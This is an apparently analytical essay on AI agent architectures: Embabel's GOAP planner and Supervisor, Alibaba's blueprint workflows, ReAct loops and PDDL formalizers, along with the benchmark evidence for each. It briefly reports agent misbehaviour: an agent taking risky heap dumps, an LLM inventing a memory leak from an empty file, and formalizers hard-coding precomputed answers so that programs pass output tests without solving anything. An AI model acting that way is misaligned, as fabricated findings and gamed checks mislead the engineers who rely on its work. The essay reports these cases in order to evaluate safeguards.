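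Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, take the strictest position. They built a system at Alibaba in which an expert's procedure becomes an ordinary program, the blueprint, and the LLM never decides which step the program takes next. The LLM may summarise a log or suggest a cause at particular points, and code checks the format of the result before using it. Qiu and colleagues distinguish between stating a rule and enforcing it. An LLM told in its prompt not to repeat a restaurant must still follow that instruction at every step, whereas a program can enforce the rule by removing used restaurants from the list.

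One of their deployments diagnoses Java servers that have run out of memory. An engineer usually needs a heap dump, a copy of everything the program holds in memory, but making one temporarily freezes the program. The blueprint therefore allows a dump only after the server has stopped receiving users' traffic. Alibaba had about six incidents a quarter from dumps on busy servers before it added this check and none afterwards. Qiu and colleagues add that nothing in the structure of a free-form agent prevented this mistake, and the agent occasionally made it.

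A planner could have prevented these incidents too, because the check is a precondition. When the precondition fails, the blueprint stops at a named step and an engineer finds out what is missing. A planner instead looks for an action that would make the condition true, and if it has one that takes servers out of service, it will use that action. This saves the engineer some work when taking them out is harmless, but stopping is better when it isn't.

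Blueprints can also be short enough for an auditor to read. Alibaba's workflow for leave requests has 87 lines, and the one for Java servers has 332. An LLM can draft a blueprint from a description, so developers don't have to write all of it themselves. Alibaba produced 53 workflows this way, and more than 90% passed a basic test and a review within five rounds of dialogue. Some of the others failed because the business rules contradicted each other, and a company would probably prefer to find such contradictions before it runs the workflow.

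Embabel's reply is that such systems become hard to extend. If the company wants to offer trains, a LangGraph developer has to add a node, connect it, and change the conditions around the flight search. An Embabel developer can add a method that returns a type the later steps already accept, which, according to Embabel, requires no edits to existing code or to a state machine definition. Orkin made the same argument about the game characters that needed to switch on the light.

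The reply was stronger when programmers typed every line, because LLMs have made graphs much easier to edit, as Alibaba's five rounds suggest. People still have to review the result, but changes to a planner may be even harder to review than changes to a graph. Instead of just reading new arrows, the reviewer has to consider which new plans an added action makes possible, and the refund action shows that these may involve parts of the system the developer didn't touch. Embabel clearly has the advantage when many teams contribute actions and nobody could maintain one graph for all of them, but the advantage is much less obvious for a dozen steps owned by one team.

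Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their blueprint failed on some test tasks, such as experiments on plant growth, because the agent had to discover something that no fixed procedure could anticipate. They recommend general-purpose agents for open-ended problems.

### The case for the model

Most general-purpose agents run a loop that alternates between reasoning and acting. Researchers introduced it in 2022 under the name ReAct, and it is simple enough to write out in full:

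```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + the user's request
repeat:
    the LLM reads the context and writes some reasoning,
        then either a tool call or a final answer
    if it wrote a final answer, stop
    run the tool and add its result to the context
```

There is no separate plan here unless the LLM writes one in its reasoning. Its choice of next step can depend on anything in the earlier tool results. Suppose the flight search returns a cheap flight on 11 May and a notice that airport staff will strike that day. An LLM that reads the notice can look for trains instead. A GOAP planner would register only that a flight list exists. As with the horoscope outage, it could react to the strike only if a developer had made it part of the world state.

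Arron Bailiss of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, argues in *Strands Agents and the Model-Driven Approach* (September 2025) that this flexibility now outweighs the benefits of a fixed path. Teams at AWS had built Amazon Q Developer, an assistant for programmers, with conventional orchestration. Each change in requirements took a lot of work, and questions outside the expected range got a canned refusal. Bailiss writes that the orchestration was "getting in the way" of what newer LLMs could do unaided. Once the teams let the LLM choose its steps, projects that had taken months took weeks. This supports Embabel's complaint that fixed workflows are rigid, although AWS drew a different conclusion. AWS also publishes the toolkit Bailiss recommends, and he gives no figures for how often the new agents make mistakes.

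Gregor Zunic is a co-founder of Browser Use, which makes software for LLMs that operate web browsers. In *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks*, he argues that frameworks fail because "their action spaces are incomplete", meaning that developers can't list every action an agent will need. This argument applies directly to planners. Browser Use had given its agent a small set of operations such as click, type and scroll. It replaced that agent with one that can use the browser's low-level control commands to do almost anything in a browser. If one approach fails, the LLM can invent another.

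For a planner, an incomplete list is an even bigger problem, because each entry takes more work. An LLM needs a plain English description of a tool, while a planner needs inputs, effects and a cost that it can calculate with. Somebody must also correct these when the tool changes. Embabel reduces the work by reading types, but types can't express everything that matters, as the horoscope for the wrong sign showed. Even Daneshi and colleagues, who favour a planner, think it may be infeasible to list everything an LLM agent could do.

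This openness makes the agent harder to test and to restrict. AWS advises continuous evaluation with statistically meaningful sample sizes, since an agent that succeeds once may take a different route next time. It still recommends graphs for processes with compliance requirements. Zunic suggests giving the LLM as much freedom as possible, then adding restrictions where tests show problems. That is sensible when a mistake means clicking the wrong link, but riskier for payments or deletions, because developers would block a harmful action only after seeing it in testing.

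### Does scaffolding lose its value?

Many supporters of model-led agents also expect code that compensates for an LLM's weaknesses to become useless, or even harmful, as LLMs improve. Zunic's title refers to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who observed that general methods with more computing power had repeatedly beaten systems built on human expertise. In *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, leehanchung (2026) applies this to agents and predicts that almost all code written to compensate for LLMs' weaknesses, including loops in which one component plans and another executes, will "dissolve into the next generation of models".

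Earlier frameworks provide some evidence for this. Microsoft once offered a planner that prompted an LLM to work out its steps before acting, and found this planning less necessary as LLMs got better at calling tools. A speaker in Sequoia Capital's *Owning Your Intelligence Starts With the Harness* recalls that developers wrote elaborate fixed steps in 2023 and 2024 because LLMs weren't yet good enough to run in a loop. LangChain's account has changed too. In 2024 Chase wrote that nearly all the advanced agents in production had custom steps. LangChain's *On Agent Frameworks and Agent Observability* (2026) describes a shift from workflows to LLMs that call tools in a loop, and argues that frameworks remain useful only if they change as fast as the models.

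Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes an agent that the company built for long tasks. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to finish too early when it approached the limit on how much text it could process, so Anthropic added code that cleared the accumulated text before this happened. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had the problem, which made the code unnecessary. Anthropic also let Claude Opus 4.6 decide how to filter the results of its own tools by writing code, a decision that the surrounding software had previously made. Giving the model this control raised its accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, from 45.3% to 61.6%.

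Neither example involves a planner like Embabel's, and Microsoft's planner was a prompt to an LLM. The examples show that workarounds for a particular weakness can go out of date. Whether this applies to GOAP depends on why a developer uses it. Daneshi and colleagues want a planner because LLMs plan poorly over many steps, so their argument would weaken as models improve. A company that uses a planner to show an auditor why it refused a refund would still have to explain the refusal, even with a better model.

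Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It recommends removing code that makes decisions for the model, but keeping separate, typed tools for actions that are hard to reverse. Software around the model can then check the arguments, record them or ask a person to confirm. This provides some of the benefits of Embabel's typed actions without a planner. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani (2026) takes the opposite direction from Zunic, recommending that developers add a safeguard after every mistake so that the surrounding code gets stricter over time. Removing restrictions and adding them can both be right for the same agent, since a model may no longer need one restriction but still fail in ways that call for another.

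The debate also tends not to treat planners as a separate category. Raykar (2025) contrasts "artisanal" designs, which encode human knowledge, with designs that follow the bitter lesson. The first group includes prescriptive workflows and specialised tools. The second includes declarative designs and models that are given an objective and some tools. An Embabel agent has specialised tools, but its developer declares a goal without specifying the sequence of steps. It differs from Raykar's second group mainly because a search algorithm finds that sequence.

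### Embabel's Supervisor

Embabel itself offers a model-led option, the Supervisor planner, in which one LLM directs a group of workers. This pattern is common in other frameworks. In LangGraph, according to an engineering course from VIPS, the supervising LLM usually reads the current state and names the next worker, repeating this until it returns the word FINISH. In Embabel, the workers are the same annotated methods that GOAP would use. The LLM receives the goal, the objects on the blackboard, and a description of what each method takes and returns.

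Embabel distinguishes the two planners by how they use types. With GOAP, composition is *type-driven*: types constrain which actions can run, as they did in StarNewsFinder. With the Supervisor, composition is *type-informed*: the LLM uses types as information about what each action does, then chooses which to call. Embabel calls GOAP deterministic but rigid, and the Supervisor flexible but non-deterministic.

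The documentation's main example, an agent that writes market research reports, shows how much this changes.

| Action | Takes | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| gatherMarketData | MarketDataRequest | MarketData |
| analyzeCompetitors | CompetitorAnalysisRequest | CompetitorAnalysis |
| compileReport | ReportRequest | FinalReport |

A person can see that the report should come last, but the types don't require that order. The only input to compileReport is a ReportRequest, which contains a topic and a list of companies. The Supervisor's LLM can write that request itself, so it could skip the research and produce the report immediately. It probably won't, but only its judgement prevents it. In the example's code, the report prompt includes only the topic, so the findings seem to reach the report only if the LLM copies them into the topic.

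With the same actions, a GOAP agent does no research. If a ReportRequest is on the blackboard, the lowest-cost plan is to run compileReport alone. If there isn't one, the planner finds no plan, because no action produces a ReportRequest. To make GOAP do the research first, the developer would have to change compileReport so that it takes MarketData and a CompetitorAnalysis.

Embabel presents interchangeable planners as an advantage and suggests testing with GOAP, then deploying with the Supervisor. For the research agent, such a test would run only one of the three steps and would not show the order the LLM chooses later. The suggestion works better for Embabel's example of an agent that prepares a meal. The final action requires a Cook and an Order, so GOAP has to produce both first, and the same inputs guide the Supervisor.

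Embabel partly limits the supervising LLM. Once an action's inputs are on the blackboard, they disappear from the action's list of arguments and the action is shown as ready, which steers the LLM towards it. The same page also describes a stronger rule that makes a tool unavailable until its inputs exist. But the sample listing shows both research tools as available while the blackboard is still empty, so the mechanism looks more like a hint than a restriction. Embabel calls the result "semi-deterministic". Fewer choices and validated outputs make a system more predictable, but the LLM may still choose differently on two runs with the same input.

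The comparison with LangGraph on that page describes one ready-made LangGraph supervisor, which has an untyped message history and tools that return plain strings. Embabel contrasts these with its own typed blackboard. According to LangChain, though, the state of a LangGraph application is usually typed.

Embabel recommends the Supervisor when the right order of steps depends on context and is hard to define beforehand, and when the developer can accept some variation between runs. It advises against the Supervisor where a company needs reproducible, auditable paths or must enforce a strict order. It also urges caution about cost, since every decision takes a call to an LLM. The other two positions, held by AWS and by Qiu and colleagues, lead to similar advice. All three would use an LLM for open-ended research and something stricter for a regulated process. They disagree about the many tasks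 in between, which follow a familiar pattern but vary in their details.

### The facts in dispute

The best design for that middle ground depends partly on how well LLMs plan. If they handle long tasks reliably, Daneshi and colleagues lose their main reason for a planner, and Alibaba's developers have less reason to write every branch. Johnson's argument would still hold, but only on the grounds of control and explanation. If LLMs still lose track over many steps, Zunic's simple loop is a poor choice for tasks that take more than a few steps.

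A planner or a graph also gives less control if the LLM makes most of the important decisions. An LLM can select the goal, fill in the objects that the planner treats as facts, and choose the flight within a step called "book a flight". The reproducibility that Tessl credits to GOAP also depends on how much the LLM decides. Someone would have to run the same request many times to learn how often the plan stays the same.

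How much protection a closed list of actions offers depends on what each action can do. Zunic's agent has a closed list too, but one of its tools can send almost any command to a browser. An Embabel action may contain an LLM with its own tools, and the planner has no control over how that LLM uses them.

Explanations matter to Johnson's case only if they help people catch mistakes. The log of the Lisbon booking would contain an accurate record that there was too little money and that cancelling the Oslo trip made up the shortfall. A manager who read this before the cancellation could stop it. A manager who approved forty such plans a day might not notice, and one who read the log a week later would be too late and would have to buy another ticket to Oslo.

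## How well models plan, and what a planner or fixed workflow adds

Daneshi and colleagues argue for a planner largely because LLMs are weak at planning, which was easy to demonstrate in 2023. PlanBench, a test set from that year, used problems such as Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. LLMs failed most of them, and did even worse when researchers replaced words like "stack" with unrelated ones, which makes no difference to a planner. In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group had built PlanBench, proposed LLM-Modulo, in which the LLM suggests a plan and a verifier, an ordinary program, checks it step by step. If an action's precondition doesn't hold, the verifier reports this and the LLM tries again. A plan that passes is correct as long as the verifier's description of the world is correct.

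### Frontier models against the best planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested newer models on much harder problems. The paper first appeared as *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier LLMs*, and the researchers have since added models from 2026. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, to reduce the risk that a model had seen the solutions in training. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench.

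Each LLM received the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes, but had no tools. Three conventional planners had half an hour per problem: LAMA (a common baseline), and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu (which had each won a track of the competition). Any valid plan counted, however long, and a validation program checked every plan an LLM produced.

| Domain (45 problems each) | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
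|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 23 | 38 | 44 |
| Floortile | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 |
| Rovers | 34 | 31 | 14 | 16 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| Spanner | 15 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport | 33 | 33 | 27 | 30 |
| All 360 | 204 | 234 | 205 | 245 |
| All 360, with names scrambled | 204 | 234 | 152 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than any of the planners, including DecStar, which solved 227. GPT-5 matched LAMA. GPT-3.5 had solved none of these problems, and GPT-4.1 had solved only 20. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps.

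Gemini's lead depends heavily on Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions many times. In Rovers, where vehicles collect samples and share limited resources, Gemini solved about half as many problems as Scorpion Maidu. The average over the eight domains is therefore a poor predictor of how well an LLM will do in other domains.

The last row of the table gives results when the meaning of words is hidden, as in PlanBench, but this time with random strings. GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer problems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer. Gemini's reasoning shows it often recognised a domain, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, from its structure alone, so some of its success may reflect familiarity. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total.

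The claim that LLMs can't plan is therefore out of date, and models released since Gemini 3.1 Pro probably do better still. Planners keep some advantages that these scores don't measure. A planner that fails usually runs out of time or memory and returns nothing, whereas an LLM can return a plan that looks fine but violates a precondition at step 40. Corrêa and colleagues could discard such plans only because they had a formal description to check them against. They didn't ask for the lowest-cost plan, and they write that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage at finding it. Embabel's A* search is supposed to find that plan. The planners typically finished within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the LLMs, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory.

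In a talk for the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, Seipp said that frontier models now beat the strongest planners on several domains, but that using an LLM as the planner is "still rarely the best choice". He would have the LLM build a planner instead.

A model that can plan 200 steps can order the few that an office agent needs, so plan length is hardly a problem. StarNewsFinder needs four steps and the Lisbon trip perhaps six. But Corrêa and colleagues gave every model a complete and correct description of the actions and the starting state. An agent that books travel has to work out much of this from a vague message and search results, and a planner needs the same information before it can start.

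### Having the model write the problem

A formalizer is an LLM that produces this description. It translates the request into a formal planning problem, and a conventional planner solves it. LLM+P, from 2023, needed a lot of help. A person supplied the PDDL domain, the file that defines the actions with their preconditions and effects, along with an example of a finished translation. The LLM wrote only the problem file, which lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. For a much simplified Lisbon trip, that file might contain

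```
(:objects  home lisbon - city   employee - person)
(:init     (at employee home)   (flight home lisbon))
(:goal     (at employee lisbon))
```

The planner guarantees that its plan is valid for the problem in the file, but it can't check whether the file matches the request. If the LLM leaves out the fact that a flight exists, the planner finds no plan, which at least signals that something is wrong. If the LLM leaves out the budget, as in the file above, the planner returns a valid plan that may cost 900 euros.

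*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the human help. The system writes both files from a plain description of the task, the names of the actions and a minimal list of their parameters. Like a coding agent, an LLM writes a draft, then chooses whether to check the syntax, run the planner, edit a file or ask a second LLM for comments on the resulting plan. It can continue for up to 50 rounds.

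Laule and colleagues tested it on 106 problems in four domains, with plans of 2 to 557 steps. A simulator executed each plan, which is a stricter test than checking whether the planner found one. All the methods below used the same LLM, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and ran once per problem.

| Method | What finds the plan | Solved | Failed in simulator | No plan from planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | planner | 95 | 9 | 2 |
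| Step-by-step prompt | LLM | 79 | 27 | does not apply |
| ISR-LLM, which revises its own plan | LLM | 74 | 32 | does not apply |
| NL2Plan | planner | 48 | 19 | 39 |
| VML_PDDL | planner | 37 | 13 | 56 |

PDDLCoder solved 89.6%, but the two older formalizers, which Laule and colleagues had adapted for the test, did much worse than asking the LLM for a plan directly. Adding a planner helps only if the translation is good enough. Many of the older systems' files had syntax errors, which a program can catch. The nine PDDLCoder plans that failed in the simulator are more worrying, because the planner had accepted the files. One or two of those failures may have come from a further LLM, which converts each plan into the simulator's format and occasionally makes mistakes.

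The second LLM, which comments on plans, catches many of these errors by noticing when a plan makes no sense. PDDLCoder uses a planner, but its reliability also depends on this check. In one domain, a robot moves rings between pegs, and the files often allowed it to take a ring from underneath another. Without the second LLM, PDDLCoder's success in that domain fell from 93.3% to 40%, and plans that failed in the simulator rose from 9 to 28 across the whole test.

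Laule and colleagues also built a version that used the same tools in a fixed order, and it solved only 60 problems, far fewer than the model-led agent. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a fixed workflow and a model-led agent with the same tools, though they didn't match the budgets exactly and a different fixed order might do better. The task was writing and debugging a file, where the next step depends on what just went wrong.

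PDDLCoder needs far more tokens than the step-by-step prompt to achieve its accuracy. It used about 173,000 input tokens and 33,000 output tokens per problem, compared with 2,500 and 7,400 for the step-by-step prompt. The extra tokens help mainly on large problems. On problems with more than 100 objects, the step-by-step prompt produced no working plans, while PDDLCoder solved even the largest problem. Weaker models gain little from the method. PDDLCoder solved one problem with GLM 4.7 Flash and none with Llama 4 Scout, mostly because these models couldn't write valid PDDL. *Training the Orchestrator (2026)* addresses the cost of these tokens by training a small local model to choose each repair step, so the system doesn't have to call a frontier model for every decision.

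Developers can train a small model to translate problems into a planner's input language. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B to write problem files for domains that a person had already defined. The planner could solve 9.7% of the syntactically valid files the model wrote before fine-tuning and 80.1% of those it wrote afterwards. Sending error messages back to the model for repairs raised this only to 80.7%. Jiang and colleagues then compared a similar small model, paired with a planner, with much larger models that planned directly.

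| System | Logistics | Zenotravel | Blocksworld, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, planning directly | 42.3% | 64.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude 4.6, planning directly | 56.1% | 97.9% | 60.5% |
| GLM-5, planning directly | 23.2% | 75.8% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B with a planner | 78.0% | 99.0% | 87.3% |

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. The small model had trained on Logistics and Zenotravel problems, and the large ones had no planner. The paper also counts a translation as successful if the planner can solve it, even if it describes the wrong problem. GPT-5.2's 6.2% is hard to reconcile with the results of Corrêa and colleagues, in which the older GPT-5 solved 12 of 45 disguised Blocksworld problems that were far larger. The prompt, or a limit on how long the model could reason, may have lowered GPT-5.2's score. The table shows that a small model with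 a planner can handle a narrow, well-defined task, but it's weak evidence about what the best models can do alone.

A formalizer may also do the planner's work unnoticed. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 translations by three models, some of them of meeting-scheduling problems. The prompt told each model to leave the solving to the program. In 85% of cases, the model started solving the problem in its reasoning anyway, and it usually reached a complete answer before writing the program.

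Most of the time this only wastes tokens, because the program then searches for the answer again. But 9% of the programs that ran reused at least part of the model's answer, and a few only printed it. A program that prints a correct answer passes every test of its output without searching. When the model's answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it produced a correct one, whereas about a third of the programs that searched independently did. Telling the models not to solve the problem reduced the behaviour by only a quarter. Replacing the names and times with placeholders, and giving the program the actual values only when it ran, removed 97% of it and didn't lower accuracy.

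Embabel and Koog avoid much of this trouble because developers write the actions before any request arrives, so the actions can't contain an answer that the LLM worked out in advance. To translate a request, the LLM only chooses a goal and fills in objects such as the StarPerson. This is closer to LLM+P than to PDDLCoder. The action definitions may contain the developer's mistakes instead of the LLM's translation errors, but those mistakes stay the same from one request to the next.

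### Planning when part of the world is hidden

Standard PDDL treats any fact that isn't in the problem file as false. This is awkward for an agent that is planning a trip and hasn't yet looked up flights. The agent can plan only as far as its known facts allow, or it can assume that a suitable flight exists and plan the whole trip.

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared cautious agents, which used only what they had observed, with bold ones, which filled in the rest and planned again when an action failed. It tested each strategy with an LLM that planned directly and with a formalizer. In one test, an agent had to find a coin in a nine-room house without knowing which rooms were connected. In another, it had to move a household object without knowing where the objects were.

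The bold and cautious strategies solved about the same share of problems, but bold agents made more failed attempts. When Huang and colleagues gave the bold agents statistics about the layout (such as that one room lies west of another 83% of the time), they needed around 40% fewer LLM calls than the cautious ones. Without the statistics, they needed only slightly fewer calls. The bold agents treated likely connections almost as facts, which worked because the statistics were accurate. Nobody tested what happens when the statistics are misleading.

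Having a planner did not clearly help. In the household test, formalizers made many more failed attempts than LLMs that planned directly. In the coin test, the cautious formalizer sometimes failed to update the agent's position in its file, so the planner found a correct route from the wrong room. Huang and colleagues recommend caution where a failed action has serious consequences or can't be undone, and boldness otherwise.

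Embabel's planner plans up to the booking on the assumption that a flight search will produce a flight list. Replanning takes much less computation in Embabel than with a formalizer, which needs another LLM call to revise its planning file, but it doesn't prevent the damage that some actions do when they fail.

The clearest result in favour of combining an LLM with a planner comes from robotics. In *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera et al., 2025), an engineer writes the preconditions and effects of a robot's actions, and an LLM turns the request into a goal. A planner chooses the actions when the robot knows enough about its surroundings. Otherwise, the LLM chooses the next action, and the system rejects any action whose preconditions aren't met. On ten real tasks with a four-legged robot, this system succeeded every time, compared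 with 50% for the LLM alone and 30% for the planner alone. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, it completed 99% of the tasks.

The experiments covered only ten tasks and used older models such as GPT-4o. The planner alone did worst partly because the tasks included vague requests and talking to people, which nobody can describe fully in advance. When the planner finds no plan, the robot can fall back on the LLM's judgement and still enforce the preconditions, whereas Embabel's GOAP agent gets stuck.

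### Alibaba's travel experiment

For fixed workflows, the most detailed evidence comes from Qiu and colleagues, who tested their blueprint on TravelPlanner. This benchmark gives an agent a request for a trip of several days and tools to search for flights, restaurants, accommodation and sights. To pass, an itinerary must meet every requirement the user states, such as a budget or a type of cuisine. It must also follow every commonsense rule the user doesn't mention, such as returning to the city of departure and not eating at the same restaurant twice.

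Qiu and colleagues wrote the commonsense rules into the program and let the LLM make choices such as which restaurant is best. They compared this program with ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, and with ATLAS, a Google system in which several LLM agents search, plan and check each other's work. All three systems used Claude Sonnet 4.

| | ReAct | ATLAS | Blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
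| Plans that keep all commonsense rules | 16.50% | 31.00% | 54.44% |
| Plans that meet all user requirements | 39.10% | 42.00% | 38.89% |
| Plans that pass on everything | 10.40% | 18.00% | 35.56% |
| Commonsense violations | 835 | 275 | 11 |
| Average steps | 14.0 | not reported | 10.2 |

The blueprint produced almost twice as many passing plans as ATLAS, and the improvement comes entirely from the commonsense rules. ReAct repeated a restaurant 156 times and ATLAS 20 times, but the blueprint never did. The program helped less with the explicit requirements, which the blueprint violated 336 times and ATLAS 265 times.

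Some of these numbers are inconsistent. Qiu and colleagues state that the test covered 1,000 requests. Eleven violations can affect at most eleven plans, so about 99% of the blueprint's plans should have kept all the commonsense rules, but the reported share is 54.44%. The blueprint's rates also can't come from 1,000 requests, even as an average over three runs. They are exactly 98, 70 and 64 out of 180, and the benchmark's separate validation set has 180 requests. ATLAS's 18.00% fits 1,000 requests but not 180. The two systems therefore seem to have been tested on different requests, which may explain some of the gap between them.

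The blueprint's rules are the ones that the benchmark's scoring program applies, and the other agents had to guess some of them. To test whether this alone explained the blueprint's advantage, Qiu and colleagues put the same rules into every agent's prompt in a further test on 100 requests. ReAct scored 17.00, ATLAS 24.50 and the blueprint 37.20.

This is better evidence, because all the systems faced the same requests and had the same knowledge. The paper describes the scores as the average share of rules that a plan follows, but by that measure the main results would put ATLAS at about 64 and the blueprint at about 71. The scores look much more like pass rates. If they are, knowing the rules helped ATLAS somewhat, but a gap of almost 13 points remained.

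The blueprint both enforces rules in code and fixes the order of the steps, and either could contribute to the remaining gap. Qiu and colleagues credit both, but they tested no agent with only one of these features. The most informative test for a developer choosing between the designs would be to give a ReAct agent the same checks as a tool, which would, for example, reject any itinerary that repeats a restaurant. This agent would be a version of LLM-Modulo, and it might close most of the gap while the LLM still chose its own steps. The researchers ruled out such additions because they would amount to rebuilding the blueprint inside its competitors.

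Changing the model mattered about as much as using the blueprint. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ATLAS scored 35.00%, about the same as the blueprint with Claude Sonnet 4. The blueprint rose only to 40.00% with Gemini, which reduced its lead to five points. That lead could disappear if both systems were tested on the same requests. With GPT-5.2, a newer model, the blueprint scored 34.10% and the best other agent 15.56%, but that comparison doesn't include ATLAS. The gap may therefore be shrinking, but these results don't establish a trend.

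Results outside travel planning are more modest. In ScienceWorld, where an agent carries out school science experiments in a text simulation, the blueprint solved 17 of 30 tasks (56.7%) and ReAct solved 13 (43.3%). The blueprint averaged 70.4% over three runs, with a reported spread of 1.9 points, which makes the 56.7% hard to explain. In ALFWorld, the blueprint completed 130 of 134 tasks and ReAct completed 122. A version of ReAct that could reflect on its mistakes and try up to three times completed 128. The blueprint took fewer steps than ReAct in ScienceWorld but more in ALFWorld (16.8 against 14.0).

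Alibaba also reports figures from daily use. Diagnosing a Java server that has run out of memory used to take an engineer about 30 minutes, and the blueprint produces a draft report in about five. Engineers accept around 60% of the drafts unchanged and another 30% after a small edit. For crashes in an Android app, the time fell from about four hours to eight minutes. These figures compare the blueprint with manual work, so a model-led agent might have saved as much time.

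The Android figures are better evidence for the value of fixed checks. The share of tickets that reported a false problem fell from about 30% to 8% after Alibaba added two rules. The workflow stops if it can't match the crash to a place in the source code, and it doesn't write a ticket if it finds no change that could have caused the crash. When the engineers removed a similar check from the Java workflow, the LLM received an empty file and made up a memory leak to explain it. Because the same system ran with and without the check, this is stronger evidence for that check than the comparison with ATLAS.

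### Time and money

Planning several steps at once can save time and money because it avoids calling the LLM again after every result, as a model-led agent does. *ActionEngine (2026)* describes a web agent that stores a site's structure as a state machine and plans the task before acting. The agent completed 91.2% of its test tasks, compared with 82.7% for Claude Code and 56.8% for AgentOccam, which reacts to one page at a time.

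| Web agent | Success | Average time | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActionEngine | 91.2% | 27 s | $0.05 |
| Claude Code | 82.7% | 87 s | about $0.40 |
| AgentOccam | 56.8% | 787 s | $0.34 |

About 22 of its failures involved searches. The agent had to choose its search terms before it saw any results, and couldn't adapt when the site used different words.

*KAIJU (2026)* compares speed more cleanly, because both designs ran in the same production system with the same tools. One planned the steps as a graph and ran independent steps in parallel, and the other used ReAct. On complex questions, the graph design took 9.5 seconds and ReAct took 28.9. On narrowly targeted questions, they took 6.3 and 11.3 seconds. Embabel's default mode runs one action at a time, so it would miss the part of the speedup that comes from parallelism.

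Planning can also make an agent slower and less accurate. In a small pilot for *VReAct (2026)*, only one of the 12 runs that followed a plan gave the right answer, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without a plan. The runs with a plan also took 43% more steps. The runs came from different configurations of the system, so planning may not explain all of the difference. But in one configuration, a second LLM reviewed the plans before they ran and rejected all five.

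### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares a planner like Embabel's, a fixed workflow and a model-led agent on the same office task. The planning benchmarks test whether a system can produce a valid plan from a complete description. TravelPlanner is closer to office work, but its agents only write an itinerary without booking anything, so they never have to handle a payment that fails halfway. No one seems to have published a benchmark of a GOAP agent that calls LLMs, including Embabel's.

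*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared several styles of planning within one system: following a predefined plan, going step by step, breaking the task into parts, and searching through alternatives. Searching worked best in ALFWorld, while breaking the task into parts worked best on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in software. Even on a single benchmark, the best style could change with the model. The LLMs didn't reliably choose the best style themselves, although examples in the prompt sometimes helped. A developer who picks a design for its benchmark results may therefore get different results with another task or model.

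Embabel would be a convenient place to run the missing test, since the same actions work under GOAP and under the Supervisor. A developer could write the Lisbon trip once for both, add a version with a fixed order, and send all three versions the same few hundred messages with the same model. Some messages should be incomplete, and some services should fail. The test would have to measure time, cost, wrong bookings, and the hours developers spent on each version. A benchmark that scores only finished plans would miss the wrong bookings.

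## Where the language model still decides the outcome

The system can make a wrong booking even when the planner works perfectly, because the planner's goal and starting facts often come from an LLM. The table follows the Lisbon request through a run and gives a hypothetical mistake for each point where the system relies on an LLM.

| Point in the run | A wrong answer | Effect on the plan | A check that could catch it |
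|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | "change a booking" instead of "book a trip" | a valid plan for the wrong task | the employee confirms the goal |
| Extracting data | 11 May instead of 12 May | same steps, wrong date | the employee confirms the date |
| Producing content | a hotel comparison that omits the best hotel | none | a reviewer, or a test of the content |
| Judging a condition | a flight that lands after the opening talk counts as suitable | the planner moves on to booking | a rule in code that compares the times |
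| Choosing tools inside an action | a search for one-way fares only | none, if a flight list comes back | validation of the tool's arguments |
| Reporting what happened | a booking that doesn't exist | the planner treats the trip as booked | a query to the airline's system |

A mistake inside an object, such as a horoscope for the wrong sign, does not change the plan unless the developer has written a condition that checks the object's contents.

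### Choosing the goal

If the developer's code sets the goal, as in Embabel's focused mode, goal selection needs no LLM. Otherwise, a ranker scores the agents or goals. The LLM may use an agent's description to choose, so Embabel advises developers to write it carefully. Descriptions are plain English, so no compiler checks them. If another team registers an agent that "handles everything to do with travel", it may start receiving requests that used to go to an existing booking agent, even though the booking agent's code hasn't changed.

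No one seems to have published error rates for Embabel's ranker, but several studies measure similar choices. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) tested Claude on sorting requests into an application's categories, and Claude got about 94% right for two applications. A conventional classifier trained on the first application scored 96.8% there and zero on the second, because it can only output categories it was trained on. An LLM needs no retraining when a developer adds a goal, so it suits a ranker well.

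Requests that fit no category are harder to classify. CLINC150, a collection of user requests, includes such cases. Claude recognised 85.6% of them and wrongly assigned the other 14.4% to a category. The paper's scores also imply that about 16% of Claude's rejections were of requests it should have accepted. In Embabel, a wrong rejection produces an error message, while a wrong acceptance starts a run towards a goal the user didn't ask for.

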